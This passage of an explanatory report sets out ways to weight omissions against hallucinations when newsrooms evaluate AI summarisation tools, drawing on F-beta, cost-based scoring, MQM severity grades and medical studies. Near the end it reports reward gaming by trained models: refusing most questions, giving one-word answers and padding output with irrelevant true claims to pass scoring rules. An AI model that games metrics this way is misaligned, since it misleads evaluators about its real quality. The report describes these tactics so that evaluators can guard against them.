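The gaps are modest but not negligible, given that the best and worst models' scores on the full benchmark differed by only 0.07. Some gap is expected, because there is more reason to include a common opinion than a rare one in a short summary. The scoring model's ratings also had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, and they may be less reliable for unusual opinions. The results show that minority views get less coverage, but they don't show how often a summary omits one entirely. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research which found that summaries can suppress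 minority opinions while remaining close in meaning to the source.

The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference, unlike in the parliamentary study. This may be because many participants made similar points, so a model that neglected the middle of the list would still find most of those points elsewhere in it. In a parliamentary debate, by contrast, each speech is the only source for what that speaker said.

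Governments already use AI to analyse consultations. The UK government's tool, Consult, generates a list of themes for each question and assigns each response to one or more of them. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested it on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials checked every response and left the tool's choices unchanged in 60% of cases. Measured against the officials' choices, the tool's F1 score was 0.76. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other. But the Scottish officials saw the tool's choices before making their own, which may have increased agreement.

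Most of the corrections were for omissions, with the officials adding a theme 1,671 times and removing one 763 times. The changes hardly affected the ranking of themes, which moved by an average of about one place or less on most questions. Makinson and colleagues consider the ranking more important for policy than exact counts. That is reasonable for common themes, but a ranking does not show concerns that are missing from the list of themes.

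Consult was poor at recognising such concerns. Officials used the label "Other", meant for reasons outside the list, 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. Officials sometimes applied it by mistake or to record general disapproval. They later found that an earlier, longer list of themes from Consult had covered most of the responses they labelled "Other". The tool had therefore often found the theme, but it was lost when the list was shortened.

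In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given". Consult had recorded people who gave an unusual reason as having given none. This is a false statement about the respondent as well as an omission, and a reporter who relied on the totals could repeat it. Officials caught these cases because they read every response, which they said they would prefer not to do in future. According to the guidance page *Consult* (2026), the tool is planned for release across government in 2027.

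## Setting weights and pass marks for each use

To choose a tool, a newsroom has to weigh hallucinations against omissions as well as count them. In the council example, Summary A is accurate but covers only 8 of the editor's 20 facts. Summary B covers 14 but makes two unsupported claims, one of them a false quotation. An editor choosing between them has to decide how many omissions are as bad as one hallucination, which depends on what the summary is for and who will check it.

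### What F-beta rewards

Researchers often combine precision and recall with F-beta, a family of scores that includes F1:

F-beta = (1 + b²)PR ÷ (b²P + R)

Here P is precision, R is recall, and b sets how much recall counts. With b = 1 (the F1 score), B scores 0.78 and A scores 0.57. People who care more about precision commonly set b to 0.5, but B still scores higher, at 0.83 to A's 0.77. A scores higher only when b is below about 0.37.

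Few editors could say whether 0.37 is a sensible value. F-beta comes from a measure in C. J. van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information retrieval* (1979), where b is how many times as much importance a user attaches to recall as to precision. The book defines this relative importance by the point at which the user would trade one percentage point of precision for one of recall. It says that precision divided by recall equals b at that point, but its own formula gives recall divided by precision. An editor who chose 0.37 would therefore accept an even trade when precision is 80% and recall is about 30%, a trade that is hard to relate to a false quotation.

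F-beta also favours longer summaries. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, rewrote 1 − F-beta as a weighted total of errors, known as a cost, divided by a number that grows with the amount of output. Each omission has a weight of b² and each false alarm a weight of 1. If an invention counts as much as three omissions, A and B have the same weighted total, but F-beta gives B 0.82 and A 0.73 because B makes more claims. Ferrer calls this "an odd thing to reward" and recommends using the weighted total itself. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) gives the same advice, with weights that reflect the needs of the task.

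### Counting the costs directly

Each omission adds 1 point to the error score, and each invention adds w points. A omits 12 facts, so it scores 12. B omits six and invents two, so it scores 6 + 2w. A is better only if w is more than 3, meaning that one invention does more harm than three omissions.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) proposes an equivalent rule for a test of short factual questions. A correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses p points. Under this rule, A scores 8 and B scores 14 − 2p, so A again scores higher when p exceeds 3.

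The value of w also determines how likely a claim must be to be true before a tool should include it. Leaving out a true claim adds 1 to the penalty and including a false one adds w, so a tool should include a claim only if its chance of being true is above w ÷ (1 + w). That threshold is 75% when w is 3 and about 94% when w is 15. Editors may find it easier to choose this percentage than w.

Ferrer suggests comparing any system with the best one that ignores its input, which here is a blank page. A blank page omits all 20 facts, so its penalty is 20. A's penalty is 12 whatever the value of w, so A is always better than a blank page. B is worse than a blank page if one invention counts for more than seven omissions.

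### How checking changes the weights

These totals assume that every error reaches the reader. Suppose instead that an editor catches 80% of inventions and no omissions. On average, 0.4 of B's two inventions would remain, so B's total would be 6 + 0.4w. A would be better only if one invention counted for more than 15 omissions. This comparison leaves out the cost of checking.

The check makes the false quotation less likely to get through, but no less harmful if it does. An evaluator who scores a tool's raw output should therefore multiply the harm of each error by the chance that the error gets past the check. If a false quotation is 20 times as harmful as an omission and editors catch four in five false quotations, its weight in the raw output is 4.

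The assumption that checkers catch no omissions is a simplification. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI-written medical summaries, looking for missing important content. Without software, they found 50.4% of the omissions. When software highlighted source sentences that the summary had probably missed, the clinicians and the software together found 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. The table shows how such rates would change the choice between A and B.

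| What the check catches | Omissions left in A and B | Inventions left in B | A is better if an invention costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 and 6 | 2 | 3 omissions |
| 80% of inventions, no omissions | 12 and 6 | 0.4 | 15 omissions |
| 80% of inventions, 50% of omissions | 6 and 3 | 0.4 | 7.5 omissions |
| 80% of both | 2.4 and 1.2 | 0.4 | 3 omissions |

A check that catches omissions and inventions equally well does not change the ratio between them. Checking favours the longer summary only when it catches inventions more reliably than omissions, as most newsroom checks probably do.

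A newsroom summarizing council meetings is unlikely to match the 79%. That figure includes every omission the software highlighted, whether or not the clinician acted on it. For long documents with short summaries, the software also had to highlight 62–72% of the source to meet its target. A 200-word summary of a three-hour meeting falls into that category, and an editor who had to read two-thirds of the transcript would save little time.

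Checking also takes time, and B has twice as many claims to check as A. If checking one claim is weighted a tenth as much as an omission, the ratio of 15 falls to 13. An editor who skims may catch far fewer than 80% of errors, so newsrooms should measure their catch rates, for example by planting errors in some summaries and counting how many the editors find.

### Grading severity

So far every omission has cost the same, though a missing soil condition matters more than a missing bus shelter. Translators have a well-developed method for grading errors, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe its usual four levels:

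| Level | Meaning | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable or reliable the text is | 1 |
| Major | Seriously affects use, for example through a significant loss or change of meaning | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

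An evaluator multiplies each error's penalty by a weight for its type, adds up the results and divides by the number of words. Omissions and additions both count as errors of accuracy. The pass mark depends on the use. In the paper's examples, a client might allow five penalty points per 1,000 words in a legal translation and 28 in technical help that users write for each other. In many systems, a text with a single critical error fails.

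In the council example, an editor graded three of A's omissions as serious and nine as mild. B has one serious omission, five mild ones, a false quotation and a mild unsupported claim. If serious omissions count as major and mild errors as minor, A has 24 penalty points. B has 11 without the false quotation, 16 if the quotation is a major error and 36 if it is critical. The choice between the summaries depends on how the editor grades the quotation. A false quotation that could damage a councillor's reputation fits the definition of critical.

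MQM needs changes before it will work for summaries. Reiter points out that an evaluator of translations can assume that everything in the source should appear, which is not true of summaries. Individual grades are also unreliable, because trained linguists disagree about how severe an error is. Lommel and colleagues say that a stable rating needs a sample of more than 3,400 words, or more than 17 summaries of 200 words.

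In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) graded hallucinations and omissions separately in medical notes. They tried 18 set-ups, most of them different prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4, on 25 consultations each. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. They classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

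| | All | Major | Share that were major | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 191 | 84 | 44% | 19 |
| Omitted sentences | 1,712 | 286 | 17% | 64 |

A hallucination was 2.6 times as likely as an omission to be major, which supports giving hallucinations a higher weight. But the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so missing content accounted for most of the serious risk. The paper's headline rates understate this difference because the hallucination rate (1.47%) is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate (3.45%) is a share of the sentences in the much longer transcripts.

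With MQM's penalties of 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one, the average hallucination in this study was about 1.7 times as bad as the average omission. Raising the penalty for major errors would increase that ratio, but never beyond 2.6. An editor who applied these medical ratios to the council summaries would choose B even without a check, because A is the better choice only if the ratio is above 3. But the medical grades cover harm to the patient, while a false quotation in the news also harms the person misquoted, so a newsroom has reason to set the ratio higher.

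Averages also hide large differences between prompts. One of the best set-ups produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and another produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The first is better only if a major hallucination is more than ten times as bad as a major omission. One failed set-up accounted for 25 of the 84 major hallucinations, so the totals depend partly on which set-ups the researchers happened to try. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts, and they tested a 2023 version of GPT-4.

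Grading of this kind is still unusual. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only one analysed the risk to patients. Newsrooms could also borrow Asgari and colleagues' rule of raising the grade when an error affects more than one patient. By the same logic, a false claim in a newsletter with 5,000 readers is worse than the same claim in one reporter's brief.

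### Weighted sums and pass marks

A weighted sum lets good content make up for any error. If one invention carries the same weight as three omissions, a tool can offset a false quotation by including three more minor facts. Those facts don't help the person who was misquoted, so there is a case for not allowing this kind of offset at all.

To apply a pass mark, the newsroom sets a maximum rate of serious hallucinations, rejects any tool that exceeds it, and ranks the rest by recall, so high recall can't make up for too many serious hallucinations. Bedi and colleagues likewise set separate limits for the two errors. They cap the chance that a document contains any hallucination the software failed to flag, and they cap the average share of omissions it failed to flag. They suggest stricter limits where missing content could do more harm, such as in medication plans for patients leaving hospital,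 and looser ones where a later reader still checks the source.

The disadvantage of a pass mark is that small differences can decide the result. With a limit of one serious hallucination per 100 summaries, a tool with 0.9 per 100 and 40% recall would pass, while one with 1.1 per 100 and 80% recall would fail. Few newsrooms could measure that difference. Confirming with 95% confidence that a tool is under the limit takes 299 summaries without a serious hallucination. For a limit of 5 in 100, it takes 59.

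A pass mark is better for choosing a tool than for accepting or rejecting each summary. When Bedi and colleagues used an automatic check to reject whole summaries, the check discarded 28–84% of them, including many with no hallucination. Flagging individual sentences kept the same risk within the limit, and reviewers had to look at only 8–24% of sentences.

Developers can game either method, sometimes without meaning to. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retested five ways of training models to make fewer factual errors. On a common set of tests, none of the trained models was significantly better overall than the model without that training. Several had learned to satisfy the scoring rule instead. One gave one-word answers to questions that needed long ones. Another raised its score on a test that ignored refusals by declining most of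 the questions.

The newsroom equivalent is a very short summary. "The council met on Tuesday" passes any limit on hallucinations, and if every fuller summary exceeds the limit, ranking the ones that pass by recall won't rule it out. A pass mark therefore also needs a minimum recall. A weighted sum does penalize missing facts, but this doesn't help if the penalty for hallucinations is so large that a blank page scores higher than B.

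If the limit applies to the share of unsupported claims, a tool can instead meet it by padding the summary with true trivia. B could raise its support rate from 87.5% to 95% by adding 24 accurate remarks about the car park, without removing the false quotation. One of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested rewarded any supported claim, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–15 points for every method that gave long answers. A length penalty may not prevent this, since *Core* (2024) suggests that a model can fill the permitted space with obvious or repeated facts.

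Evaluators can prevent most padding by setting a maximum length and counting serious hallucinations per meeting instead of per claim or per word. If they use a weighted sum, they should also weight facts by importance, or a tool can raise its score by listing who attended. They should count missing attributions too, because a tool can avoid misattribution by leaving out names.

The two methods work best together. Pass marks can set a limit on serious errors and a minimum for recall, and a weighted sum can then rank the tools that meet both.

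### Proposed weights for four uses

The weights in this table are judgments that no experiment has established. They apply to errors that reach the intended user, who is a reporter in the case of alerts and briefs and a member of the public in the other two uses. A mild omission has a weight of 1 in every use. A serious omission leaves out an important fact without making the rest of the summary misleading. A meaning-changing omission has the same weight as a serious hallucination in every use, because both leave the reader believing something false. The last two columns give the total penalties for A and B.

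| Use | Serious omission | Mild unsupported claim | Serious hallucination or meaning-changing omission | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10 | 1 | 5 | 39 | 21 |
| Background brief | 5 | 1 | 10 | 24 | 21 |
| Published summary | 5 | 2 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Debate record | 10 | 2 | 25 | 39 | 42 |

For alerts, missing an important story counts twice as much as raising a false lead, because a missed story may never be found, whereas a reporter can usually dismiss a false lead after a few minutes with the recording. At these weights, a tool should raise any item with at least a one-in-three chance of being a real story. If two false leads for every real one make reporters ignore the alerts, the weight for false leads is too low. A reasonable pass mark is finding 80% of the stories an editor considers important, with a cap on items per meeting so that a tool can't pass by flagging everything.

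A false claim in a background brief does more damage because the reporter may build questions around it or repeat it from memory. But the reporter will normally speak to the people involved before publishing, so the error should carry less weight than one in text that goes straight to readers. Omissions matter too, since a reporter who has never heard of a dispute will not ask about it. A limit of 5 briefs in 100 with a serious error would suit this use, provided every claim links to its source.

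For published summaries, the highest weight is MQM's penalty for critical errors, because a false claim can injure a named person and spread to other outlets. To pass, no more than 1 published summary in 100 should contain a serious hallucination, and no more than 1 in 100 should contain a meaning-changing omission. If editors catch 80% of the serious hallucinations, up to 5 in 100 of the tool's drafts can contain one. The limit for drafts with meaning-changing omissions stays at 1 in 100 unless editors can show that they catch those too. A newsroom that covers forty meetings a week would need about eight weeks to collect the 299 summaries for this test.

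An editor's check before publication can also reverse the choice between A and B. If the editor catches 80% of B's unsupported claims and no omissions, B's expected penalty falls from 37 to about 15, while A's stays at 24. A newsroom that checks every claim should start from B, and one that publishes summaries without checking them should use A.

Both errors have a high weight for debate records, because people consult them to see who took each position and whether anyone objected. Leaving out a speaker whose argument somebody else also made is a serious omission. Leaving out the only speaker who held a position is a meaning-changing omission, with a penalty of 25. To pass, a summary should include every distinct position with a named speaker, and every quotation should match the transcript word for word. Evaluators also need to count who is left out across many debates.

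Two of the four results are close enough that a small change in the weights would reverse them. A would win for background briefs if the weight for a serious hallucination rose from 10 to more than 13, and B would win for debate records if it fell from 25 to less than 22. Before relying on a ranking, an editor should recalculate it with other weights that colleagues consider reasonable. If the winner changes, the editor will learn more from reading the tools' worst errors than from adjusting the weights further.
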